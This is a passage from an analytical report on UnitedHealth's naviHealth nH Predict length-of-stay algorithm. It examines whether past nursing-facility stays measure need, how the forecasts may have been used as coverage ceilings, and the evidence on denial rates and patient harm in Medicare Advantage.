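naviHealth's database might also mix stays that it managed with stays that it did not. Suppose the plan cuts all longer stays, but half of the records used for retraining come from patients elsewhere whose stays nobody cut. The forecast then settles at 17.5 days, while the plan's own patients stay only 15 days on average. Outside data would slow the drift and stop it well above 10 days. They would also make the forecast too high for the plan's own patients, so coordinators would meet a limit on overruns easily. Lynch's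 complaint that her target was nearly impossible doesn't fit that pattern very well, though one coordinator's experience can't rule it out.

The illustration's biggest simplification is that it assumes each patient's need is known. Suppose the patients who stayed 30 days needed only 20, and their facilities kept them longer for the money. Cutting their stays to 20 days would eliminate ten unnecessary days each and harm nobody. The records would look the same as before, and retraining would still lower the forecast to 16.7 days. In the next round, two-thirds of the patients would lose 3.3 days of care they needed, because the records don't show how many days each patient needed.

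## Does past length of stay measure how much care a patient needs?

UnitedHealth Group said in a court filing that nH Predict helps to anticipate, "based on past experience", when a patient will leave a nursing facility. But to end coverage, a plan has to decide whether the patient still needs skilled care every day, which is a different question. Objective drift is the gap between what a company trains a model to predict and what it then uses the model to decide or enforce. Critics of nH Predict are largely objecting to this gap. The insurers' best reply is that past stays, properly adjusted, are a fair guide to need.

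### Four different numbers of days

A hypothetical patient is recovering from a broken hip. Similar past patients stayed 17 days on average. If nobody acted on a forecast, she would leave on day 20, because she can't afford the daily charge that starts on day 21. She needs 26 days before she can manage safely at home. She would meet Medicare's coverage test for the first 23 days. After that, she would need only custodial care, such as help with washing.

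A model trained on records of past stays estimates the first number, 17. Its estimate is also a reasonable guess at the second, 20, if she resembles the past patients and gets similar treatment. That is good enough for someone ordering a wheelchair ramp, who needs the second number. Setting a coverage cut-off requires the fourth number, 23, which nobody knows when she arrives because it depends on how she recovers. If her plan stops paying on day 17, she loses six days that Medicare covers, even though the model was right about past patients.

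*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a case of this kind. In 1995 a team including the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. One model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, probably because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the doctors needed to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone got the same care, and the model was dangerously wrong about that.

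The death records were accurate, so cleaner data would not have helped. Tal calls this problem "target specification bias" and argues that it leads people to overestimate how accurate a medical model is. Even if naviHealth counted every past patient's days perfectly, it would have a record only of how long people stayed given their insurance, family and facility.

### Why patients leave when they do

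Money affects when patients are discharged. In *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) examined 5.6 million admissions in Traditional Medicare between 2012 and 2016. Patients most often left on day 20, the last free day before most had to pay more than $150 a day. The journalist Lisa Rapaport reports that in a separate study of more than 4.5 million discharges, 131,558 patients left on day 19, 220,037 on day 20 and 121,339 on day 21. The day-20 count is about 94,000 higher than the average of the days before and after. There is no medical reason for that jump, so the extra departures probably had something to do with the copayment.

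The jump alone doesn't show whether these patients left too early or too late. *Medicare SNF Payment Policy*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that facilities might keep patients longer than necessary while the days are free to the patient. The extra days would cost Medicare money but probably not hurt patients, while leaving too early might.

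Werner and colleagues tested this with 291,134 admissions of patients who had already used some of their free days and so would face the charge sooner. Each day already used shortened the new stay by about 0.3 days, and each day cut from a stay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point rise in readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital. This suggests that the charge led some patients to leave too soon, though the effect on a typical patient may be smaller because these patients had more illnesses than most.

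Private plans set their own charges. *First-dollar cost-sharing for skilled nursing facility care in medicare advantage plans* compares seven plans that began charging members $25 to $150 a day from the first day of a stay with seven similar plans that did not. After adjustment, the charge was associated with 87 fewer facility days a year per 100 hospitalized members. The share of members who used a facility did not change significantly, so the charge probably reduced days mainly by shortening stays.

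naviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so it probably contains stays that an insurer cut short. These are the records that pull a retrained forecast downward. Death and relapse also produce short stays. A patient who needed 40 days but returned to hospital on day 3 may appear in the data as a three-day stay. This isn't rare: about 14 percent of the patients in Werner and colleagues' full set of admissions were back in hospital within 30 days of leaving it. naviHealth counts short stays toward its staff target, but whether nH Predict leaves them out of its forecasts is not public.

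### Obermeyer's argument

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that "length of stay is not some biological variable". He said that stays also depend on family support, whether patients can get around their homes, and what they can afford. In his view, the algorithm is "learning all the inequalities of our current system", since some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance.

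Two of the influences he lists, family support and the layout of the home, are partly legitimate because they can affect whether a patient meets Medicare's test. A model that forecasts a longer stay for someone who lives alone may therefore match the test more closely than one that uses only the diagnosis. Ability to pay, however, is not part of the test.

Obermeyer had studied a similar problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which examined a widely used program that helped health systems select patients with complex needs to receive extra help. The program predicted what patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them, and the program gave them the same score as white patients who were considerably healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting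 extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

When past stays are used to measure need, random errors matter much less than consistent ones, because stays that are too long and too short cancel out in the average of a large database. But if poorer patients consistently leave three days too early, the forecast for patients like them will be three days too short, however many records naviHealth collects. Rapaport reports that people who left when the free days ran out were more likely than those who left a day earlier or later to live in poor neighborhoods and to have several chronic illnesses.

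More detailed data can make this worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows when omitting a factor from a model improves its predictions of the outcome people care about. Its main example is a model trained on rearrests but used to judge the risk of reoffending. If police patrol one neighborhood heavily, including a person's address may improve the prediction of arrest but worsen the estimate of crime. Likewise, a measure of poverty could improve a forecast of when patients leave but worsen an estimate of how long they need to stay. It is unknown whether nH Predict's forecasts use the location and "social vulnerability" data in naviHealth's database, and nobody has published a test of the program for this kind of bias.

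### When an average becomes a ceiling

Even if past records measured need perfectly, ending payment at the average stay would cut off care that some patients need. Suppose ten patients look alike in the program's data but need 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 22, 30 and 48 days of care. The total is 180 days, and the average is 18. If the plan stops paying for everyone at 18 days, seven patients lose nothing, and the other three lose 4, 12 and 30 days. Together they lose 46 days, about a quarter of all the care the group needs, and most of that loss falls on one patient.

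Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, made the same point to Ross and Herman: "The people who are the neediest are going to suffer." She added that patients' conditions often change suddenly, so nobody can know on admission what will happen later.

Real stays vary at least as much as those in the invented group. Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, found that private-plan members in 2021 stayed an average of 21.5 days, with a standard deviation of 21.8, compared with about 12 in the invented group. Real patients whom the program classes as similar would vary less than the whole population, though how much less is not public. The researchers also assumed that stays without a recorded end lasted the full 100-day period, which adds to the spread.

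A model could produce the median or the 90th percentile instead of the average. Half the patients stay longer than the median and half stay less, while nine in ten stay no longer than the 90th percentile. The table shows what happens in the invented group if the plan uses each number as a ceiling. The fourth column gives the days that patients could stay beyond their needs before reaching the ceiling, if facilities kept them that long.

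| Forecast used as ceiling | Patients who lose needed days | Needed days cut | Unneeded days still possible | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 13 days | 5 | 66 | 16 | 8.2 days |
| Mean, 18 days | 3 | 46 | 46 | 9.2 days |
| 90th percentile, 30 days | 1 | 18 | 138 | 15.6 days |

Of the three forecasts, the median has the lowest average error, but it also takes away the most care. The error is the number of needed days cut plus the number of unneeded days still allowed, divided by the ten patients. Choosing a model by this measure treats cutting a day of necessary care as no worse than allowing an unneeded one. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which discusses models that support human decisions, uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for models that only partly reflect what matters to the people deciding. A developer who thought a day too few was nine times as bad as a day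 too many could train a model with that weighting, and it would predict the 90th percentile.

A plan would reasonably object to a 30-day ceiling, since a facility could keep the patient who needs seven days for a month. No single limit can prevent that without cutting off coverage for the patient who needs 48 days, but a reviewer who examines both patients could.

### The severity-adjusted benchmark

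naviHealth's answer is that it doesn't give everyone the same number. A company white paper, Leibensberger (2019), in *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?*, explains how its "severity-adjusted" comparison works. naviHealth matched patients with past ones on how well they functioned at admission, how serious their other illnesses were, and which of 17 groups their main diagnosis fell into.

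This kind of adjustment helps a good deal. Suppose the program can separate the seven patients in the invented group who need 17 days or less from the three who need more. The two groups' average needs are about 11.4 and 33.3 days. Ceilings at those levels cut about 23 days of needed care, half as many as a ceiling of 18 for everyone. However, four patients lose days, including the 12-, 14- and 17-day patients, who each lose a little but would lose nothing under the single ceiling. Better adjustment shrinks the losses, but some will remain unless the program can tell every patient apart.

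The white paper also shows that the past patients came from a "Best Practice" dataset of the top-performing facilities, not from a cross-section. naviHealth chose those facilities for efficiency and for how well patients functioned. At one health plan in the Northeast, the average stay fell from 18.7 days, which was 29 percent above the resulting targets, to 14.1 days, which was 3 percent below them. Both pairs of figures imply a target of about 14.5 days, about four days shorter than ordinary care at that plan before stays fell.

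A number like that reflects a view about how long patients should stay. The white paper calls the program's output "predictions" in one place and "utilization targets" in another, which is objective drift within a single document. naviHealth may have changed its method since 2019, but if it still uses a group like this, that could help explain a case former staff described to Ross and Herman. A woman whose right side was paralyzed after a stroke got a forecast of 20 days, although the average for severely impaired stroke patients is almost double that.

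Learning from the best facilities is a sensible way to improve care. naviHealth's check on patients' function should have screened out facilities that sent people home too early, but not those with easier patients, who would both leave sooner and function better. Suppose 100 facilities give identical care, but their average stays vary around 20 days with a standard deviation of 2, because of luck and unrecorded differences between patients. The ten with the shortest stays would average about 16.5 days. A company that made those ten its benchmark would be asking the other 90 to match stays that weren't the result of better care.

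The white paper says it would be "a gross misinterpretation" to treat 14.1 days as right for everyone, and that naviHealth adjusts a patient's expected stay when there are obstacles to discharge. If supervisors compared actual stays with the updated figure, the staff target would have been much less rigid than it sounds. Former employees' accounts of pressure to meet the projected date suggest that the target was rigid, but none of the published documents shows which figure supervisors used.

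### Goodhart's law

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a pattern in the data is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded this as the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four versions of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished.

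The causal version of Goodhart's law fits nH Predict best. It applies when a measure is correlated with a goal but changing the measure does not change the goal. Patients who recover quickly go home early, so short stays are correlated with good recoveries in the records. Ending a patient's coverage early shortens the stay without speeding up the recovery.

In the regressional version, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so picking the highest scorers also selects for favorable errors. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The ten lucky facilities are another example, so this version fits the "Best Practice" benchmark, though how closely depends on how well naviHealth's adjustments worked.

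The extremal version concerns relationships that hold in the usual range and break down beyond it. Cutting an average stay from 25 days to 20 might remove mostly waste, while cutting it from 15 to 10 might remove mostly care. This could well be true of nursing-facility stays, but the published figures don't show at what length cuts would begin to remove more care than waste.

The adversarial version requires someone to game the measure. The clearest evidence of gaming concerns the facilities. Until October 2019, Medicare paid facilities more if they gave more therapy. Leibensberger quotes a CMS memo saying that the therapy they reported was often "just enough to surpass the relevant therapy minute threshold". naviHealth's coordinators also had a reason to game their target, but there is no direct evidence of how many did.

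The mathematical work on Goodhart's law asks how much damage to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the measure becomes less and less informative but the goal keeps improving. They write the measure as

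M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For an insurer that wants to eliminate waste, M could be the days it cuts, G the unneeded days among them and ξ the needed ones. In the group of ten, a ceiling of 18 days gives M = 46, G = 0 and ξ = 46.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of pushing a measure up depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. If they are common enough, the highest values of the measure come mostly from the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the relationship between the discrepancy and the goal also matters. In one of their examples, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, and pushing the measure up drives the goal toward its minimum.

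These theorems apply only loosely to nursing-facility stays, because they describe what happens as someone pushes a measure toward its limit, and a plan can't cut more days than a patient would have stayed. They still identify a real danger. An insurer looking for the largest possible savings will find the patients whose forecasts fall furthest below their needs, such as the patient who needs 48 days but has a forecast of 18.

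### Are recorded stays too long?

Insurers can also argue that past stays overstate need. Penn LDI's *Medicare Advantage Special Needs Plans Linked to Use of Inferior Hospice Care* notes that Traditional Medicare's generous daily payments may lead facilities to extend some stays. On this view, a model trained on such records would forecast too many days, and a plan that followed its forecasts would cover more care than patients need.

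The best evidence for this comes from Roy and colleagues, who compared similar people in private plans and Traditional Medicare between 2015 and 2021. Private plan members spent 6.3 fewer days in a facility and were slightly more likely to regain abilities such as dressing and bathing. If the extra days in Traditional Medicare had done much good, the private plan members should have fared worse. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* supports the same conclusion. When retired Ohio state employees moved out of a private plan, they got more intensive care, with no change in deaths or in readmissions within 30 days.

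But Roy and colleagues excluded patients who had recently been in a hospital or nursing facility, so their results may not hold for the people with the greatest needs, who are also the most likely to stay longer than predicted. They could also say little about how much of the caregiving families took on. Achola, Stevenson and Keohane (2023), in *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes*, used patients' own reports and found that fewer private-plan members said their functioning had improved during care.

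Estimates of how much an extra day helps patients also differ widely. Penn LDI cites research in which an extra day lowered the chance of returning to hospital within a week of leaving the facility by only 0.15 percentage points, far less than one would expect from Werner and colleagues' figures. Many stays in Traditional Medicare are probably somewhat too long and some too short, with the short ones concentrated among people who can't afford the daily charge. The average length of stay could therefore look about right even if it is wrong for both groups.

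The insurers therefore have good reason to use past stays to question a facility whose patients, taken together, stay much longer than similar patients elsewhere. They have much less reason to use past stays to judge a single patient's needs, even if they are right that those stays are inflated. Suppose each of the ten recorded stays in the earlier example was 20 percent longer than the patient needed. The average need is then 15 days, so a ceiling of 18 looks generous. Yet the patient who stayed 48 days needed 40, and the one who stayed 30 needed 25. Of the 46 days that the ceiling cuts, about 17 are waste and 29 are needed care, and the plan can't tell which are which without examining the three patients.

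## Did managing to the forecast cut care, and were patients harmed?

Insurers can reduce nursing-facility care by refusing more admissions or by ending stays sooner. The public figures on refused admissions are much better than those on shortened stays. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the admissions figures from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60 percent of private-plan members. UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose steeply as naviHealth took over its reviews, but the forecast is only one of several possible causes.

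### Refused admissions

UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care (skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals) in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care barely rose, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, because post-acute requests are only part of the total. The subcommittee reports a 172 percent increase in the post-acute rate, but its own figures work out to 161 percent, and rounding can't explain the difference. Its other headline figure, a ninefold increase for nursing facilities, is correct.

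| Share of admission requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing facilities | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

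These are refusals of admission before any appeal, not decisions to end stays early. They also don't show that fewer people were admitted. Requests for nursing facility admission rose by 27 percent over the period, so the number UnitedHealthcare approved at the first attempt also rose, from about 212,000 to about 238,000.

The rates also don't show how many refusals were wrong. The best evidence comes from the inspector general of the federal health department, who reviewed a sample of requests that private plans had denied in 2019 and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. If that share applied to UnitedHealthcare's roughly 34,400 nursing-facility refusals in 2022, about 4,500 would have been wrong. The true figure could well be higher, since the inspector general found that post-acute stays were among the most likely areas for wrongful denials.

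### What else changed at UnitedHealthcare

In March 2021, an internal UnitedHealthcare committee announced in its agenda that post-acute care for the company's private Medicare members was "moving" to naviHealth. The first full year of that arrangement was 2022. But about a quarter of the increase for nursing facilities had already happened by 2020, possibly because of naviHealth's earlier work for UnitedHealthcare, which began in mid-2019.

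The other insurers' figures make the link between naviHealth and denials less certain. Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019, although it suspended some of these reviews during the pandemic. CVS handled its post-acute requests internally, and every year it denied a larger share of requests for nursing facilities than UnitedHealthcare did.

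Blaming nH Predict specifically is harder still. UnitedHealthcare's refusals also rose sharply for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the program. These hospitals account for about 40 percent of the additional post-acute refusals between 2019 and 2022. If the company is right, something other than the forecast probably caused those refusals. However, naviHealth's January 2022 presentation indicates that coordinators used nH Predict to choose a placement while patients were still in the hospital. If they did, a result that favored a nursing facility could have counted against a request for a rehabilitation hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the program decided admissions.

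UnitedHealthcare was also introducing more automation. In early 2021 it tested a model that separated requests it could approve automatically from those its staff had to review. According to committee minutes, the test produced "faster handle times" and more denials, which the company attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model that spring. In April it also approved software that pointed reviewers to the main evidence in a file and saved six to ten minutes per request. Either tool could have raised denials while leaving the final decision with a person. But the published minutes don't show how far UnitedHealthcare used them for nursing-facility requests, which naviHealth was taking over at the time.

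The admission rules that naviHealth relaxed in November 2023 were separate from the forecast. According to documents that Ross and Herman obtained, the patients whom frontline staff had to refer to a physician included:

- most permanent residents of nursing homes
- people whose dementia or other cognitive impairment affected their ability to take part in daily therapy or benefit from it
- people with wounds, even wounds that exposed bone
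- people moving from a long-term acute care hospital to a nursing facility

naviHealth later made exceptions for some permanent residents, such as those with a new feeding tube or intravenous antibiotics.

A current and a former employee said the physicians refused most of these requests. If a permanent resident broke a hip and needed daily therapy after leaving hospital, the rules required the case to go to a physician, who usually denied it. The employees thought someone with the same injury who lived in an apartment would probably have got the care. naviHealth disputed that physicians almost always refused, but also said it did not know its denial rates. It said it sent these cases to physicians because they were complicated.

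That is a reasonable ground for sending a patient with an exposed bone to a doctor, but a weaker one for sending nearly every permanent resident, because where people live is a poor guide to whether they need daily therapy for a new fracture. After naviHealth relaxed the rules, frontline staff could approve permanent residents who met Medicare's criteria as assessed with InterQual, another UnitedHealth-owned tool. Ross and Herman don't say when the rules began, so it's unclear how much of the rise between 2019 and 2022 the rules could explain.

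Training alone may also raise denials. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. In late 2021, more than 120 of its reviewers attended each of two training sessions on requests for such care. Both sessions taught them how to explain denials, and one stressed the hospitals' high cost. The subcommittee found no evidence of whether predictive software contributed. Part of the rise was a return to the pre-pandemic level, since the rate had been 57.3 percent in 2019.

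Requests to UnitedHealthcare for home health care more than quadrupled in naviHealth's first full year, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company was sending patients home instead of to facilities. UnitedHealthcare had begun to require prior authorization for some home care that hadn't needed it before, and Medicare had halved the standard payment period for home health from 60 days to 30. Both changes would raise the number of requests even if patients went to the same places as before.

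### The companies' figures on shorter stays

naviHealth's own publications deal more directly with length of stay. In Leibensberger's white paper, the data on the Northeast health plan where average stays fell from 18.7 to 14.1 days run from the third quarter of 2014 to the first quarter of 2019. Over that time, returns to hospital fell by 3 percent, discharges to the community improved by about 4 to 6 percent, and patients' function at discharge stayed about the same relative to the benchmark.

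If these figures are right, the plan's patients spent less time in facilities without obvious harm to their health. They got more therapy each day, about 1.5 hours instead of 1.3, but may have got less over a whole stay. If they got 1.3 hours every day of the longest average stay and 1.5 every day of the shortest, the total fell from about 24 hours to 21.

But there was no comparison group, and 18.7 and 14.1 days are the highest and lowest averages in the series, so some of the difference between them is random variation. Stays were also getting shorter where no private plan managed them. In the Traditional Medicare group that Roy and colleagues studied, the average nursing-facility stay fell from 35.5 days in 2015 to 26.2 in 2021, a drop of 26 percent, compared with 25 percent at the Northeast plan. The two sources count days differently and the Traditional Medicare data include the pandemic,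 so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, some of the drop at the Northeast plan would probably have happened without naviHealth.

Patrick Conway, the Optum executive in charge of naviHealth, and two colleagues gave broader figures in *The Future of Home and Community Care* (Conway, Rosenblit and Theisen, 2022). They wrote that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20 percent per episode of care and shortened nursing-facility stays by 15 to 25 percent. They gave no source or method for either figure and no baseline for the shorter stays. A reduction of that size would take roughly three to five days off an 18.7-day stay, which fits the white paper.

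The company's figures are good evidence that naviHealth aimed to shorten stays and believed it had succeeded. They are much weaker evidence of how many days it cut. They can't show what the forecast contributed, because naviHealth's staff also talked to families, arranged home care and pressed facilities to discharge patients, any of which could shorten a stay.

### CVS's Post-Acute Analytics

CVS ran a similar program with a different vendor, Post-Acute Analytics, which monitored patients in nursing facilities in real time, using artificial intelligence and a link to the patients' electronic medical records. CVS listed savings on medical care as the program's main source of value. The program began in Ohio and Kentucky in 2021 and had approval in 16 states by late 2022.

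The subcommittee's documents show that financial pressure shaped the plans. In April 2021, a CVS vice president told colleagues that she had to find $19.5 million in 2022 savings for the Medicare business, apparently in time for the company's annual bid to Medicare. Post-Acute Analytics was the largest of the ideas that followed. CVS first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but by November the company projected that an expanded version would save $77.3 million.

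If the program succeeded, CVS planned to set up a medical review team and judge it partly on how much it reduced stays in nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals. That goal would have been cruder than naviHealth's variance target, which allowed more days for patients with longer forecasts. CVS ended the program in 2023. The published documents give projected savings rather than results and do not show what happened to patients. They are evidence of what another insurer wanted from such software, but not of harm.

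CVS's work on admissions also shows how an insurer's definition of a mistake can affect a model. In 2019 it tested software that would approve some facility admissions automatically, and counted an approval as a "mistake" if CVS staff thought the company should have refused. On past requests from private Medicare members, a version tuned for savings had a 1.5 percent mistake rate and a projected net gain of about $3.6 million, while a version tuned to approve as many requests as possible had a 2.1 percent mistake rate and a projected net loss of more than $400,000.

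With the savings version, the mistake rate was 5.2 percent for post-acute admissions and 0.5 percent for ordinary hospital admissions. CVS then suggested approving only 2 percent of post-acute admissions automatically. A person would review the rest, so the software could not refuse anyone. But the published calculation counts only the cost of care that CVS would rather not have paid for, and omits the harm to patients whom reviewers wrongly turn away.

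### How private-plan patients fared

Several independent studies compare private plans with Traditional Medicare. They can show whether patients did worse where stays were shorter, but they don't isolate naviHealth's clients.

*Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (2018) found that private-plan members with hip fractures stayed 5.1 fewer days than similar Traditional Medicare patients in the same facility. They also received about 463 fewer minutes of therapy in total, and 12 fewer minutes a day. Differences between facilities can't explain these gaps because the study compared patients within the same facility. The Senate subcommittee lists the study among those in which private-plan patients did as well or better despite using less care.

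The largest recent study, by Roy and colleagues, was published in October 2025. People choose their own coverage, so a simple comparison of private plans with Traditional Medicare could confuse a plan's effect with its members' health. The researchers used the rapid growth of private plans to reduce this problem. They looked for private-plan members in 2021 who resembled people in Traditional Medicare in 2015 and might have stayed in Traditional Medicare if private plans had not spread. They then compared the change in this group's outcomes with the change among similar people in Traditional Medicare.

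| Outcome within 100 days of leaving hospital | Private plans, 2015 to 2021 | Traditional Medicare, 2015 to 2021 | Difference in change, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days in a nursing facility, among those who entered one | 39.6 to 21.5 | 35.5 to 26.2 | 6.3 fewer days |
| Returned to hospital | 26.7% to 22.8% | 24.5% to 23.1% | 1.5 points lower |
| Died | 11.2% to 11.3% | 10.8% to 11.3% | 0.3 points lower |
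| Improved in daily activities during a first nursing-facility stay | 17.4% to 22.1% | 18.7% to 19.8% | 2.7 points higher |

This is strong evidence against widespread, serious harm from shorter stays in private plans. It is less informative about nursing-facility patients, because the figures for deaths and returns to hospital cover everyone who left hospital, and only about 16 percent of the private-plan group in 2021 went on to a nursing facility. Even substantial harm to those patients could be hard to see in the total.

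Suppose 5 percent of the private-plan members who enter a facility lose coverage too early, and this raises their chance of returning to hospital by 20 percentage points. The readmission rate would rise by 1 point among all nursing-facility patients and by about 0.16 points among everyone who left hospital. An improvement elsewhere could easily mask increases this small.

The result for daily activities is more relevant because it covers only nursing-facility patients. But about a fifth of the stays had no usable assessment, and the measure stops at discharge or around day 30, so it would miss someone who went home and then declined. The two private-plan groups also differed, with 44 percent of the 2015 group enrolled in Medicaid as well, compared with 21 percent of the 2021 group. The researchers adjusted for this, but such a large shift may have come with other differences they couldn't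 measure.

Traditional Medicare may also be an imperfect benchmark. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports on a study in which Traditional Medicare patients used less post-acute care where private plans had a larger market share. If doctors and facilities treat all their patients the way private plans prefer, comparing the two programs will understate how much the plans have changed care.

Private plans looked worse when Achola and colleagues asked patients whether they had improved. Patients may notice problems that a facility's assessment misses. However, this sample of 2,357 people is much smaller and isn't limited to nursing facilities.

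The insurers' argument for shorter stays depends on good care at home, and the evidence on that care is mixed. Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, compared about 107,000 private-plan patients with 178,000 in Traditional Medicare. The private-plan patients had shorter periods of home care and fewer visits from nurses, therapists and aides, and they were less likely to improve in mobility and self-care. Roy and colleagues also found shorter periods of home care in private plans, but slightly more improvement in daily activities. Neither study suggests that private plans generally make up for fewer facility days with more days of home care.

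Some patients may also stay longer in hospital before moving to post-acute care. LeadingAge reports that an analysis by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that private-plan members stayed two to nine days longer than Traditional Medicare patients before that move. A coalition of hospitals, businesses and hospital associations commissioned the analysis, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage members have longer hospital stays than those with traditional Medicare*. NORC didn't test whether prior authorization caused the longer stays.

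If the delay is real, Roy and colleagues' results could overstate the reduction in institutional care, because they count days only from hospital discharge. A patient who waits five extra days in hospital and then spends six fewer days in a nursing facility spends one less day in institutional care overall, but the study would show a reduction of six. Some of the recovery could also have happened during the wait.

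### Natural experiments on shorter stays

*Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* compared Ohio retirees whose mandatory private plan ended with people who remained in private plans. This comparison is better in one respect, because the retirees had not chosen to leave their plan.

The retirees' rates of death and return to hospital did not change, which is reassuring, but the study included only 4,613 of their hospitalizations. If half of these came before the switch and half after, and 20 percent of patients returned to hospital, chance alone could move the difference in return rates by more than 2 percentage points in either direction. A smaller harm could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also called for longer follow-up that measures how well patients function.

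By contrast, Werner and colleagues' study of Traditional Medicare copayments found that returns to hospital rose by 1.5 percentage points for each day cut from a nursing-facility stay. If the same effect applied to the 6.3-day difference in Roy and colleagues' study, the rate would have risen by about 9.5 points among nursing-facility patients, or about 1.5 points among everyone who left hospital. Roy and colleagues instead found a fall of 1.5 points. For both studies to be right, people who never entered a facility would have to have done about 3.6 points better in private plans, which is a large difference.

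A more likely explanation is that different kinds of days were cut. People who leave because they can't afford the daily charge may give up care they need, while a plan that reviews cases may cut some days that do little good. This supports the insurers' claim that review can be better than a blunt financial limit. It also suggests that the harm depends on which days a plan cuts, so ending coverage near a forecast date could do more harm than private plans' cuts do on average.

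Roy and colleagues excluded people with recent stays in hospitals or nursing facilities, so evidence on the neediest patients has to come from other studies. *Medicare-Covered Services Near the End of Life* looked at a much sicker group, 654,007 people who were in hospital during their last six months of life, between 2016 and 2018. It found that, among patients who left hospital alive, private-plan members were 5.2 percentage points less likely to go to a rehabilitation or nursing facility and 1.1 points more likely to go home with no care at all. This isn't proof of harm, because some dying patients would rather be at home and rehabilitation may do little for them. But going home without any help is harder to defend as a substitute for a facility.

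### Programs that manage stays

The closest published study of stay management is *Post-Acute Care for Medicare Beneficiaries in Accountable Care Organizations* (Colligan and Branand, 2020). It examined one Medicare program for accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share in the savings if they hold down the cost of caring for their Traditional Medicare patients. The organizations shared performance data with nursing facilities and placed their own staff in them, and some also shared financial risk with them. Spending on nursing facilities fell, and days in them appeared to fall, though less clearly.

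This suggests that close management can reduce the use of facilities even when no insurer is deciding whether to end coverage. But these organizations treat patients as well as managing their costs, so they may bear more of the consequences if a patient goes home too soon. Their results may not hold for a contractor whose staff have a length-of-stay target.

No published study appears to have tested naviHealth in this way, although the company has had access to people who could do so. Vincent Mor, a co-author of *First-dollar cost-sharing for skilled nursing facility care in medicare advantage plans*, has been a paid consultant to naviHealth and chair of its scientific advisory board, according to a disclosure in *Potentially More Out of Reach*, by Fashaw‐Walters, Rahman and colleagues. MedPAC examined private plans again in its June 2026 report to Congress, but Connole (2026), in *MedPAC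 and Length of Stay Question for MA Plans*, describes that work as covering the finances of hospitals and post-acute providers.

### Harm to individual patients

Some patients clearly suffered financially. Frances Walter spent her savings on care that a judge later said her insurer should have covered. That loss would not count as harm in any of the studies of health outcomes. Physical harm is harder to establish in a single case, because nobody knows what would have happened if the patient had stayed in care.

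Gary Bent had a fever and pain in his head and neck when he went home after his third denial. The next morning his wife could not rouse him, and he spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. Nurses at the facility might have caught the infection sooner if he had stayed. But it could have begun before he left, and he was recovering from surgery for brain cancer, so it's impossible to say how much the discharge contributed to the illness or to his death the following March.

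The connection between lost coverage and harm is more direct for Michelle Freed's mother. UnitedHealth's plan stopped covering her in October 2023, and she went home against her family's wishes, still on a feeding tube for 15 hours a day and unable to use the bathroom alone. Her family hired a private caregiver, but Freed's mother developed pressure sores because she could not change position, and she later went to an emergency department. Staff in a nursing facility could have turned her regularly, although sores can develop there too.

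A current naviHealth employee also told Ross and Herman that some patients who had been refused admission went home, fell and returned to the emergency room in less than a week. These accounts make it likely that some patients were harmed, but they can't show how common harm was, or whether it was more common than among similar patients whose coverage continued.

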